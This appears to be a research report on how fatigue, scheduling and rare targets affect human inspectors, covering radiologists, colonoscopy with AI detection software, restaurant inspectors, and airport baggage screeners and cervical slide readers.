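*Daytime, evening, and overnight* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) compared error rates at different hours for 5.9 million remotely read scans. For advanced scans, the rate of major discrepancies was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For common scans, it was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. Compared with daytime, overnight readings had 8 more major discrepancies per 10,000 advanced scans and about 1 more per 10,000 common scans. Sicker patients at night could explain some of the gap.

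One experiment avoided that problem by giving radiologists a fixed test. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) describes how Hanna and colleagues showed radiologists 20 bone X-rays at the end of a nine-hour day shift and again at the end of a nine-hour night shift. They took longer after the night shift, 36 seconds per case compared with 25 after the day shift, but were less accurate. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton give the accuracy scores as 0.926 after the day shift and 0.806 after the night shift, a much larger drop than Krupinski's team found after an ordinary working day. Because both shifts lasted nine hours, the likely causes are lost sleep and the body's daily rhythm. Only 12 people took part, seven of them trainees.

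Radiologists don't always make more errors at night. Aquino and colleagues also report a study of children's radiologists in which peers found the fewest mistakes in reports from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., although the workload per radiologist was highest then. People who tolerate night work well may be more likely to choose it. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, a 2025 study of emergency scans, supervisors corrected night reports slightly less often than day reports. The night staff wrote 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 during the day, and had 24 hours' rest before each shift. Either of these may have helped them avoid errors.

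### Why a batch and a tenth hour are different tests

The batch studies and the shift studies can both be right. A radiologist who reads 35 mammograms in half an hour has been concentrating for only a short time, possibly in the morning after a full night's sleep. By the tenth hour of a shift, the same radiologist has done a day's work, has been awake longer and may have a backlog. A short break between batches can restore attention, but it can't make up for lost sleep or reduce the backlog.

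Steady performance within each batch therefore doesn't rule out a decline over the day. Suppose a reader catches 80% of cancers throughout the first batch of the morning and 70% throughout the last batch of the evening. Reversing the order within either batch would not reveal the decline. The CO-OPS researchers did not record how many hours readers had worked or what else they had done that day. They found no benefit from reversing the order, either in batches that were the first of the day for both readers or in later ones, but this comparison doesn't show whether readers did worse in the later batches.

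Hospital radiologists on call also do different work from screening readers, who answer one question about one part of the body, hundreds of times, for women without symptoms. On-call radiologists may have to notice any of dozens of conditions while a doctor waits for the answer. Fatigue could affect on-call work more, even after the same number of hours.

### Reading with AI

There is still little evidence on whether radiologists working with AI become less accurate over a shift. Some recent studies have measured reading time instead. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists spent less time on mammograms that the AI had labelled normal. This is efficient when the label is right, but it means that a cancer the AI misses will also get less human attention, whatever the time of day.

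AI can also add to the reading workload. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a 2026 British study, the AI flagged 1,345 cases for further review. About 90% of these reviews took senior readers no longer than an ordinary reading, which averages 59 seconds. The reviews found 11 more cancers, or roughly one for every two hours of reading. The readers dismissed over half of the flagged cases after checking the women's earlier mammograms, so they were not simply accepting the AI's suggestions.

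Other radiologists have trusted AI far more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. These losses are much larger than the six points that Norwegian radiologists lost over 300 cases, but the two studies measured different things and the experiment made errors unusually common.

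Using AI to remove clearly normal scans would shorten the queue, but other changes to the work might offset that benefit. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton expect the remaining cases to be harder and more tiring, although the higher share of cancers among them should help readers catch more. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) adds that regularly seeing normal scans helps radiologists remember what healthy anatomy looks like. The saving in work may also be modest. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), Norwegian researchers estimated that replacing one of the two readers with AI would halve the time spent on screening mammograms but have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because these mammograms are already quick to read.

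## Colonoscopy with and without AI assistance

In a colonoscopy, a doctor or specialist nurse passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching the lining on a screen. The aim is to find and remove polyps, small growths on the lining. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites research linking each extra percentage point to a 3% lower risk of bowel cancer appearing between scheduled examinations.

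Detection software analyses the video during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor reviews this output in real time, with a few seconds to decide whether to look closer or carry on, and must also find whatever the software misses. Unlike a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a polyp can slip behind a fold almost at once, so colonoscopy is closer than mammogram reading to the watch-keeping tasks in which psychologists found the vigilance decrement.

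On average, the software helps. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The detection rate rises when more patients have an adenoma, and nobody knows how many did, so it is not a catch rate. Some trials came closer to measuring a catch rate by examining each patient twice in a row. In those trials, doctors missed 35.3% of adenomas without the software and 16.1% with it.

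### Time of day without AI

Older studies of doctors working without AI had mixed results on time of day. Lu and colleagues cite one in which doctors who worked a full day found adenomas in 26.1% of morning patients and 21.0% of afternoon patients, and another in which polyp detection fell by 4.6% with each hour. They also cite studies that found no decline when doctors worked three-hour shifts or had 45 minutes for each patient. *Proximal Sessile Serrated Adenomas Are More Prevalent in Caucasians* reports that, in more than 100,000 screening examinations, doctors were 1.14 times as likely to find advanced growths in the afternoon as in the morning.

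Differences between patients seen at different times of day may account for some of the declines. Thurtle, Pullinger and colleagues (2014), in *Colonoscopic polyp detection rate is stable throughout the workday*, examined 2,576 colonoscopies at a hospital in Norwich, England. Doctors found polyps in 46.4% of morning patients, 35.9% of afternoon patients and 37.2% of evening patients. But 54% of the morning patients, compared with 20% of the evening patients, had come through the national screening programme, which refers people with blood in their stool. The morning patients were also more than six years older on average. After adjustment for these and other differences, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower in the afternoon than in the morning and 15% higher in the evening, but neither difference was statistically significant.

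Most of the evening doctors had already worked a full day, so the Norwich results are some evidence against a large effect of long hours. However, these doctors usually did only one colonoscopy session a day, with at most five patients, so the results don't show what happens to a doctor who does colonoscopies from morning to evening.

### The Wuhan and Montreal studies

Two studies of AI assistance seem to reach opposite conclusions. Lu and colleagues reanalysed two randomised trials at a hospital in Wuhan, with 1,780 patients in all. They counted an examination as late if it ended in the last two hours of the morning or afternoon session. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract by Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), used 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal to compare the first three procedures of a doctor's day with the fourth to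 seventh.

| Detection rate | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan, early | 13.73% | 22.95% | 9.2 |
| Wuhan, late | 5.70% | 22.06% | 16.4 |
| Montreal, procedures 1–3 | 39.4% | 49.9% | 10.5 |
| Montreal, procedures 4–7 | 40.9% | 39.9% | −1.0 |

In Wuhan, detection fell by more than half without AI assistance and stayed level with it. In Montreal, detection was stable without assistance but fell by 10 points with it, to roughly the unaided level. The Montreal doctors lost the software's benefit but did no worse than they would have without it.

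The contrast shrinks when the Wuhan "AI" group is split up, because the group combined two kinds of software. One draws boxes around possible polyps, and the other monitors the withdrawal, warning the doctor when the camera is moving too fast or has slipped past a stretch of bowel. More than three-quarters of the AI group had the withdrawal monitor, alone or with the boxes.

| Wuhan group | Early | Late |
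|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Boxes only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Withdrawal monitor only | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

With boxes alone, detection fell by 10.6 points, about as much as in Montreal. The group had only 268 patients and the fall was not quite significant (p = 0.08), but the result gives little reason to think that boxes keep detection steady. The steady overall rate came from patients whose doctors had the withdrawal monitor, which affects how the doctor handles the camera and doesn't require anyone to judge a suspected polyp.

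The monitor may have worked partly by keeping doctors from hurrying. Without AI, the share of withdrawals that took less than six minutes rose from 47% early to 57% late. With AI, it was 19% at both times. But the increase in short withdrawals would by itself have lowered detection without AI only from 13.7% to about 12.9%. Among withdrawals of at least six minutes, detection without AI still fell from 17.5% to 7.1%.

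The late unaided figure also rests on few patients. Doctors found adenomas in 15 of 263, compared with about 36 expected at the early rate. The trials assigned the software at random but not the time of the appointment. Among late patients, 37% had come for a diagnosis rather than for screening or follow-up, compared with 27% of early patients. Lu and colleagues adjusted for this, but the difference between early and late patients is still less certain than the difference between patients examined with and without AI.

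### How certain the Montreal result is

Huang and colleagues report a significant fall in assisted detection and no fall in unaided detection, but this doesn't show that the two changes differed. The gain in detection from the software shrank by 11.5 points between the early and late procedures, and the published intervals imply a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the difference just misses statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

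The estimates for late procedures are imprecise, especially for the unaided ones, whose interval runs from 32.9% to 49.5%. The gain from the software late in the day could be anywhere from about −11 to 9 points, a range that includes the 8-point gain typical in trials. The evidence that the benefit disappeared is even weaker for the average number of adenomas found per patient. The software added 0.27 adenomas per colonoscopy early in the day and 0.11 late, and the interval for the late figure (−0.09 to 0.31) includes the early one.

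In a Danish trial, by contrast, the benefit of detection software was if anything larger later in the day. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues, 2025) reports on four hospitals that alternated between two weeks with the software and two weeks without it, for 795 patients in all. The software raised the detection rate from 46.7% to 57.7% before noon and from 46.3% to 61.9% after noon. The gain was 4.6 points larger after noon, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points. The trial makes a general afternoon loss of benefit less likely, but it doesn't directly test the fourth to seventh procedures, because an afternoon patient may be the first on a doctor's list.

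Two smaller studies add little. Vilkoite, Tolmanis and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, randomised 400 patients of two doctors in Riga. From morning to afternoon, the gain from AI shrank from 11.6 to 8.6 points for one doctor and grew from 6.1 to 13.1 for the other, but each rate was based on only about 50 patients. *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on the Adenoma Detection Rate throughout the Day* (2023) analysed 303 colonoscopies and found that detection declined over the day without AI (p = 0.015) but not with it (p = 0.65). The researchers concluded that AI helps to overcome the decline. Yet the overall detection rate was 39% with AI and 43% without. If the software kept detection up late in the day, doctors using it must have found fewer adenomas than unaided doctors earlier on, which would be a strange effect.

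### Alert fatigue

Huang and colleagues suggest that the Montreal doctors had alert fatigue, in which people who receive many alerts respond to fewer of them, including the correct ones. *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy* describes a study that counted an average of 27 false alerts per colonoscopy, most of them set off by folds and other parts of the bowel wall. At that rate, a doctor has seen about 80 false alerts before starting the fourth procedure of the day. Most are very brief, though, and few need a second look.

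Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, tested whether false alerts matter. Doctors at a centre in Seoul examined 3,047 patients with one of two systems or without software. Both systems had found every polyp in benchmark tests, but their false-positive rates were 3.2% and 0.6%. The detection rate was 44.3% without software, 43.4% with the system that had the higher false-positive rate and 50.4% with the other. The false alerts seem to have cancelled the whole benefit, although the two systems may have differed in other ways.

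This supports part of the explanation. But doctors with the noisier system also removed more tissue that turned out not to be a true lesion (29.2%, against 23.8% without software). If they had learned to ignore the boxes, they should have removed no more of this tissue than unaided doctors did. It seems more likely that the false alerts distracted them or led them to act on some of the wrong boxes.

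The Seoul results are also averages that don't compare early procedures with late ones. Alert fatigue can explain a decline within a day only if it wears off overnight. A doctor who has learned over several weeks that most alerts are false will still know it the next morning, and would dismiss correct alerts as readily at the first procedure as at the sixth. The Montreal pattern must therefore have a cause that rest reverses, such as tiredness from checking each alert.

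Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how doctors responded to alerts. They cite the benefit of longer withdrawals as further support for alert fatigue. Each additional minute raised detection by 10.5% early and 10.1% late with the software, and by 21.6% early and 15.3% late without it. This does not seem to help their case, since alert fatigue should have changed the figures for assisted procedures, which were nearly the same early and late.

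### Patients, doctors and software left off

Ordinary tiredness or hurry should also have lowered unaided detection in Montreal, but there was no sign of a drop. The stable unaided rate also counts against a general change in case mix. Differences between patients could still explain the result if those examined late with the software had fewer adenomas than those examined late without it. Random assignment would make that unlikely, but Huang and colleagues don't report how patients ended up in each group, and the only adjustment they describe is for withdrawal time.

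*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Real-time Adenoma Detection and Classification During Colonoscopies*, a trial registered by the same hospital, CHUM, randomly assigns patients to rooms with or without detection software. Doctors in the equipped rooms are free to leave it off. If the 1,700 colonoscopies came from a similar design, and the analysis counted everyone in an equipped room as assisted, then doctors switching the software off later in the day would produce the Montreal pattern. Late patients would still lose protection, but a break would not necessarily restore it.

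MDedge describes a study in which doctors at a Houston cancer centre, given the choice, used the AI software in only about half of cases. In a survey there, 82% worried about too many false alerts and 59% found the system too distracting. If the Montreal researchers counted only procedures in which the software was running, doctors' choices of which patients to use it for could have biased the comparison in either direction.

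Differences in skill could also explain this. Only doctors with long lists reach a fourth procedure, and if those doctors are already good at finding adenomas, the software may help them little. In *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared colonoscopies performed before and after a Chinese hospital installed detection software, 17,604 in total. Male doctors' detection rate rose from 26.1% to 28.8%. Female doctors' rate started higher, at 30.1%, and did not improve significantly.

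A much larger study found no such limit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers American veterans' hospitals, some of which were randomly selected to receive the software. Across more than 334,000 colonoscopies, detection improved for doctors of all skill levels, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026).

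Differences in skill would also have to be implausibly large to explain the Montreal result on their own. If the doctors who reached a fourth procedure did half of the early procedures and gained nothing from the software at any hour, the other doctors would have had to gain 21 points, more than twice the usual benefit, to produce the average early gain of 10.5. Chance, perhaps combined with doctors switching the software off, is at least as good an explanation as alert fatigue.

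### A trial that could decide

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomise both the use of the software and the patient's place in the doctor's day. Each doctor would work with and without the software, both early and late, and would not be able to switch it off when it was assigned. Case mix and skill would then differ between the four conditions only by chance.

The researchers would also need to record every box and how the doctor responded to it. If alert fatigue is the cause, doctors will dismiss more correct boxes late in the day, and the decline will be smaller in an additional group using a system with fewer false alerts. If doctors are instead hurrying the withdrawal, fewer polyps will appear on camera and the software will have fewer to mark. In the unaided group, the software could run with its boxes hidden to count the polyps that it recognised but the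 doctor missed. A second examination of some patients would reveal adenomas that both the doctor and the software had missed.

Such a trial would need about 4,800 colonoscopies, divided equally among the four main conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that an 8-point benefit had disappeared completely. It would need more if results vary a lot between doctors. The veterans' hospitals already have records of many times that number. Sorting those records by each patient's place in the doctor's schedule would show much more precisely whether the benefit fades, but not whether doctors had stopped heeding the alerts.

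## Restaurant and food-safety inspection

A restaurant inspector, like a doctor looking for polyps, searches for faults without knowing how many there are. Citing a violation takes evidence, paperwork and sometimes an argument with the owner, while passing an item takes almost no effort. We would therefore expect a tired inspector to become more lenient, which makes food inspection a closer match for checking AI output than parole hearings are.

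*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) tested whether an inspector's schedule affects the number of violations cited. The data, described in an earlier version called *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), cover 12,017 inspections of 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses by 86 inspectors. Three-quarters of the inspections were in Lake County, Illinois, and the rest were in Alaska and Camden County, New Jersey. The average inspection lasted about an hour and produced 2.4 citations. Crowded days were rare, with inspectors making three or fewer inspections on 82% of days.

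The researchers compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment on different days. This cancels out permanent differences, such as a lenient inspector or a dirty kitchen. They also adjusted for the month and year, the type of inspection, how often the establishment had been inspected, the inspector's experience, whether the inspector had been there before, and whether the visit began between 11 a.m. and 4 p.m.

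### Changes over an inspector's day

The table gives the main results from the *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, with intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Circumstance | Change in citations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each hour already spent inspecting that day | −3.7% | −5.8% to −1.6% |
| Inspection likely to run past the usual finishing time | −5.0% | −9.5% to −0.2% |
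| Each violation cited at the previous establishment | +1.7% | +0.9% to +2.5% |
| Previous establishment had become clearly worse | +8.2% | +2.6% to +14.1% |

In the statistical model, each hour of inspecting multiplies the expected number of citations by the same amount, so after h hours

expected citations = citations at the start of the day × e^(−0.038h)

After three hours, inspectors cited about 11% fewer violations, or roughly one fewer violation in every four inspections. The decline was 4.3% an hour for minor violations and 2.9% for critical ones, which contribute more directly to illness. The decline in critical violations was not quite significant at the 5% level. In the earlier version of the paper, which counted previous inspections instead of hours, Ibanez and Toffel found no significant decline in critical violations.

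The body's daily rhythm is an unlikely explanation, because the decline remained when the researchers adjusted for the hour each inspection began. Workload is harder to rule out, because the model did not adjust for the number of inspections planned for the day. An inspection can follow four hours of other inspections only on a busy day, and an inspector with a long list may hurry from the first visit. Some of the apparent effect of time on task may therefore come from hurrying on busy days.

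Ibanez and Toffel also found no clear sign that the number of citations recovered after longer gaps between inspections. This is weak evidence against the value of rest, since inspectors probably spent many of the gaps driving or doing office work.

### The wish to finish on time

An inspector who stops halfway through an inspection has to drive back another day to finish it, and the departments discourage overtime. Inspectors therefore have a reason to hurry through a visit that starts late in the afternoon, even after a morning of light office work, but not through one at noon, even if they are tired. A longer afternoon break could reduce tiredness, but it would also delay the last inspection and increase the pressure to finish.

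The researchers identified these inspections by adding the length of the establishment's previous inspection to the starting time of the new one. If the result was later than the inspector's average finishing time on earlier days, they counted the inspection as likely to run over. About a quarter of inspections met this definition. The inspectors went ahead with these visits and apparently shortened them, whereas the judge in Glöckner's simulation put off long cases until after a break.

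Ibanez and Toffel used the length of inspections to separate the two causes. Inspections at risk of running past the end of the inspector's shift were 4.3% shorter, but inspectors cited violations at about the same rate per hour. This suggests that they stopped sooner but were no less effective. By contrast, each hour an inspector had already spent inspecting that day was associated with a 3.1% shorter inspection and fewer violations cited per hour.

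This test is suggestive, but inspectors have to write up each violation, so an inspection may be shorter because the inspector found fewer problems. Shorter visits may also explain much of the 3.7% hourly decline. If so, the decline may reflect inspectors trying to finish their lists as much as tiredness.

The researchers' method of identifying possible overruns creates another problem. Suppose a restaurant usually has two violations but has five on one visit. That visit takes a long time, so the restaurant's next visit is more likely to count as a possible overrun. If the inspector finds two violations on each of the next two visits, the average across the three visits is three. The visit after the bad one then has a third fewer violations than average, even though the inspector didn't hurry.

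The data show signs of this pattern. Establishments had averaged 3.1 violations on the visit before a possible overrun, compared with 2.3 before other visits. Ibanez and Toffel argued that this difference would work against their finding, because dirtier places should produce more citations. But when each establishment is compared with itself, an unusually bad previous visit makes the current one look better. With only about three and a half inspections per establishment, temporary bad results could produce nearly the whole 5% drop if they accounted for half of the difference.

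Other results also make the end-of-shift effect less certain than the hourly decline. The effect was no longer significant after adjustment for the exact hour of the day, although this is a demanding test because the hour and the end of the shift are so closely related. It also appeared only in minor violations. In support of the effect, citations fell further as the predicted overrun grew, with about 10% fewer when the inspection was predicted to run more than an hour and a half late. But longer previous visits also produce longer predicted overruns, so the problem with the definition could also contribute to this pattern.

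### Carry-over from the previous inspection

Inspectors also tended to cite more violations at an establishment when they had cited more at the previous one. After citing five more violations than usual, an inspector cited about 9% more at the next establishment. Each additional violation at the previous inspection predicted an increase of 1.7%, compared with 1.0% for the inspection two earlier and 0.7% for the one three earlier. The association was about as strong after a night's break as within the same day, so tiredness is unlikely to explain it.

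A worse result at one establishment affected the next inspection more than an improved result did. When an establishment had at least two more violations than at its previous inspection, the inspector cited 8% more violations at the next establishment. When it had at least two fewer, there was no detectable change.

Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad inspection worsens the inspector's mood and gives the impression that businesses in general ignore the rules, so the inspector looks harder at the next kitchen. Most of the increase in violations cited came from inspectors citing them at a faster rate, with little extra time on site.

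But inspectors may also go through strict and lenient periods, for instance after a supervisor's warning. High violation counts would then cluster even if no inspection affected the next, much as similar rulings clustered before the Israeli parole boards. Neighbouring restaurants could also share a temporary problem, such as pests. Comparing each inspector and establishment with their own averages removes only constant differences, so it doesn't rule out these explanations. If the carry-over is real and people who check AI output have the same habit, they would scrutinise a faulty item more when it follows an obvious failure.

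### What fewer citations mean

Nobody knew how many violations each kitchen really had, so the researchers could not calculate a catch rate. The number of citations depends on two unknown quantities:

citations = violations present × share that the inspector finds and records

Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors miss some real violations but don't cite violations that aren't there. Inspectors need evidence for a citation, and the inspectors interviewed for the study supported the assumption. If kitchens are equally clean early and late in an inspector's day, fewer citations must mean that the inspector is catching a smaller share of violations. For example, a catch rate of 60% would fall to about 58% after an hour of inspecting.

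Even then, inspectors may have noticed the later violations and chosen not to record them. Ibanez and Toffel acknowledge that inspectors sometimes coach staff on a borderline problem instead of citing it. That would mean a higher threshold for citing violations, with no loss in the ability to detect them. A restaurant that fixes the problem after advice may be as safe as one that receives a citation, although the official record will make it look cleaner than it was.

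The number of violations cited depends on the inspector as well as the kitchen. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors making their second visit. In Ibanez and Toffel's data, inspectors returning to an establishment cited about 11% fewer violations, a difference as large as the estimated effect of three hours' work. Sending a different inspector might therefore improve detection more than sending the same one earlier in the day.

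### Whether later kitchens were cleaner

Inspectors had some control over their routes. Each covered a territory for two or three years and was told to prioritize establishments due for inspection and to group nearby ones together. If inspectors left the cleaner places until last, citations would fall during the day even if they remained equally thorough.

Ibanez and Toffel found almost no sign of this. Establishments with 2.5 more violations on their previous inspection came only 0.02 places later in the day's sequence. Comparing each establishment with itself also removes any lasting difference between early and late stops, but not a recent change that the inspector knew about, such as a new manager who had cleaned up the kitchen. Kitchens might also get cleaner during the day, but inspectors told the researchers that they were more likely to get dirtier as more customers arrived.

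A more serious possibility is that restaurants inspected later had been warned. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) studied 8,375 inspections of restaurants in Las Vegas casinos, hotels and shopping malls, where an inspector often checks several places in one visit. The first inspection is a surprise, but the other restaurants have time to prepare. On average, their inspections began 84 minutes after the inspector arrived.

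The same restaurant received 21% more demerits and 31% more citations for critical violations when its inspection came first. The difference was concentrated in faults that staff could correct quickly, such as poor handwashing. For faults such as broken plumbing, it was close to zero. To check whether tired inspectors could explain the result, Makofske included later inspections only if they began within an hour of the start of the inspector's day. The difference remained about the same.

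This could explain some of the decline that Ibanez and Toffel attribute to fatigue. If surprise inspections produce 21% more citations than inspections with a warning, then a warning reduces citations by 17%. If one in five later establishments had a warning, average citations would drop by about 3.5% after the first inspection, close to the estimated effect of an hour's work.

Warnings probably don't explain the whole decline, though. Ibanez and Toffel left out days when an inspector's recorded visits overlapped, which removed some food courts and shops inside grocery stores. In Las Vegas, a warning reduced critical violations most, but in Ibanez and Toffel's data the hourly decline was smaller for critical violations than for minor ones. This comparison is rough because the health departments may define "critical" differently.

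### Missed violations and better schedules

In the best case that Ibanez and Toffel consider, inspectors would cite 11% more violations, or 267,000 more a year if about a million American food establishments were each inspected once a year. Less than half of this increase comes from fixing the schedule. The scenario also doubles the carry-over from bad inspections, and the researchers give no tested method for doing that. In the earlier version, removing both schedule effects raised citations by 4.5%, of which 3.1 points came from the effect of earlier inspections and 1.4 points from the effect of possible overruns.

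The estimates of illness are much less reliable. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported that Americans could avoid 19 million illnesses a year. The best case in the study's final version is 21 million fewer illnesses and 44% fewer hospitalisations for foodborne illness. It is hard to believe that 11% more citations could prevent nearly half of these hospitalisations, which include cases caused by food cooked at home.

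The calculation relies on a 2003 study in which Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie attributed a 20% fall in hospitalisations to the introduction of restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles. Ibanez and Toffel combined that fall with a 5% improvement in inspection scores and assumed that every 1% increase in citations would cut hospitalisations by 4%. They call the results an illustration and acknowledge the uncertainty.

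Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that more data did not support the 20% fall. A large salmonella outbreak had raised hospitalisations in Southern California before the grades began, and the original method found the same "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their conclusion but accepted that the fall was not significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. Given this dispute, there is no sound basis for estimating the number of illnesses from missed citations.

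The proposed schedule changes don't depend on those numbers. Ibanez and Toffel recommend limiting the number of daily inspections, spreading work more evenly across the week and visiting high-risk establishments earlier. They also suggest moving meetings and other office work to the end of the day. Unfinished paperwork can wait until the next morning more easily than an unfinished inspection, so this should reduce the pressure to hurry.

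A daily limit on inspections makes sense only if the extra ones can be moved to another day. By the study's estimate, the fourth inspection of the day still produces about 89% of the citations it would have produced first thing in the morning, so cancelling it would lose far more than it saved. If an inspector has five one-hour inspections on Monday and one on Tuesday, doing three each day instead would raise total citations by about 2.5%, if the hourly decline really comes from the earlier work.

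## Legal limits for airport X-ray screeners and cervical slide readers

A daily limit on food inspections has only been proposed, but the law already limits how much airport baggage screeners in Europe and cervical slide readers in the United States may inspect. Screeners check X-ray images of bags for weapons, explosives and other banned items. Slide readers, known as cytotechnologists, examine cervical cells under a microscope for signs of cancer or of changes that can lead to it. Both groups inspect many items, few of which contain what they are looking for.

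### What each law limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long airport screeners can view X-ray images without a break. People who screen cabin bags "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop viewing images for at least 10 minutes, and they usually spend that time on other work, such as searching bags by hand. The rule applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow, so a screener on a quiet lane can stay longer. Similar rules cover hold baggage and cargo. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) amended the regulation again, with changes the Commission describes as minor.

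The American rule, section 493.1274 of the federal laboratory regulations, limits workload. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting all the laboratories where they work. People who read slides for less than eight hours have a lower limit:

maximum slides = hours spent reading slides × 100 / 8

Someone who reads for four hours may therefore examine 50 slides. At the limit, a reader has an average of 4.8 minutes for each.

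Under the rule, the 100-slide limit also "must not be employed as an individual's performance target" (quoted by ASCT, a cytotechnologists' society, in a 2012 comment to federal advisers). A supervisor must set a personal limit for each reader based on measured performance and reassess it at least every six months.

| | EU rule for baggage screeners | US rule for slide readers |
|---|---|---|
| Time without a pause | 20 minutes | no limit |
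| Items in a day | no limit | 100 slides |
| Average pace | no limit | 12.5 slides an hour |
| Personal limits | no | yes |

A screener who alternates 20 minutes of viewing with 10 minutes of other work can legally view images at any speed for 320 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A slide reader must keep a moderate average pace but can legally work all morning without a break. Neither limit depends on the time of day.

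### Why people miss rare targets

Airport screeners are more likely to miss a bomb because passengers almost never carry one. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe's team later found it among newly trained airport screeners too.

A stricter threshold seems to be the main cause. Someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should flag bags less readily when threats are rare, because more of the flags would be false alarms. In the standard model, with bell-shaped groups of equal spread, the threshold that minimises mistakes lies above the midpoint between the two groups by this many standard deviations:

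ln((1 − prevalence) / prevalence) / d'

For a reviewer with a d' of 2.49, as in the example at the start of this report, the shift is zero at a prevalence of 50% and 1.85 at a prevalence of 1%. The catch rate drops from 89% to 27%, even though the reviewer can tell threats from harmless bags as well as before. A screener should shift much less than that, because missing a bomb is much worse than searching a bag needlessly.

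People also answer "no threat" faster when targets are rare, so they might miss more targets simply because they hurry. *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes a summary of an experiment that tested this explanation by putting targets in 98% of the images. People raised more false alarms but did not rush their frequent "threat" answers, so haste alone cannot explain the effect of target prevalence on errors.

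Some misses happen because people press the wrong button. Fleck and Mitroff found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many misses disappeared when people could correct the answer they had just given. Wolfe and two colleagues replied in 2009 that people still often missed some types of rare target. Even so, a button for taking back the last answer is a simple safeguard.

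Screeners take time to settle on a threshold for flagging bags. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, gave 71 professional screeners two one-hour tests, one with threats in half of the bags and the other with threats in one bag in eight. The screeners knew these shares in advance, but their false alarm rates still changed between the first and second 20 minutes, falling when threats were rare and rising when they were common. The rates then held steady. In the test with rare threats, the change could have been mistaken for fatigue if there had been no other test to compare it with.

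The experiment also casts doubt on d' as a measure of sensitivity. The screeners' d' was higher when threats were rare, although they spent less time on each bag. Like Wolfe's team before them, Buser and colleagues thought it implausible that rarer threats made people both faster and better. A more likely explanation is that bags with threats vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless bags do, which violates the assumption of equal spread. They therefore used a more general measure:

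dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of the harmless bags divided by the spread of the bags with threats. The estimate of s is 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.89. When s is 1, the formula gives d'.

The difference matters for judging whether a reviewer has tired. Suppose a reviewer who catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound items becomes stricter and wrongly flags only 2%. If s is 0.65 and the reviewer's ability hasn't changed, the catch rate falls to 72% and d' rises from 2.49 to 2.63. If the catch rate instead fell to 67%, d' would stay at 2.49 even though the reviewer's ability had declined.

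Earlier research suggests a similar value of s for chest X-rays. If that value also applies to mammograms, a stricter threshold would explain only about three points of the six-point fall in the Norwegian radiologists' catch rate over 300 cases, rather than five. The other three or so would be a loss of sensitivity.

### Measuring catch rates with fictional threats

Because real threats are too rare to show how well screeners work, many airports use software that projects prerecorded images of guns, knives and bombs onto the X-ray images of real bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. The software records whether the screener flags the bag, which gives a catch rate, and immediately notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. Screeners also see more threats this way, which should counteract the low-prevalence effect.

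*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) tested how far airports can trust these scores, using 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one airport over four years. Buser repeatedly split each screener's results at random into two groups and checked whether people who scored well in one also scored well in the other. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning roughly 70% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between screeners and the rest was chance.

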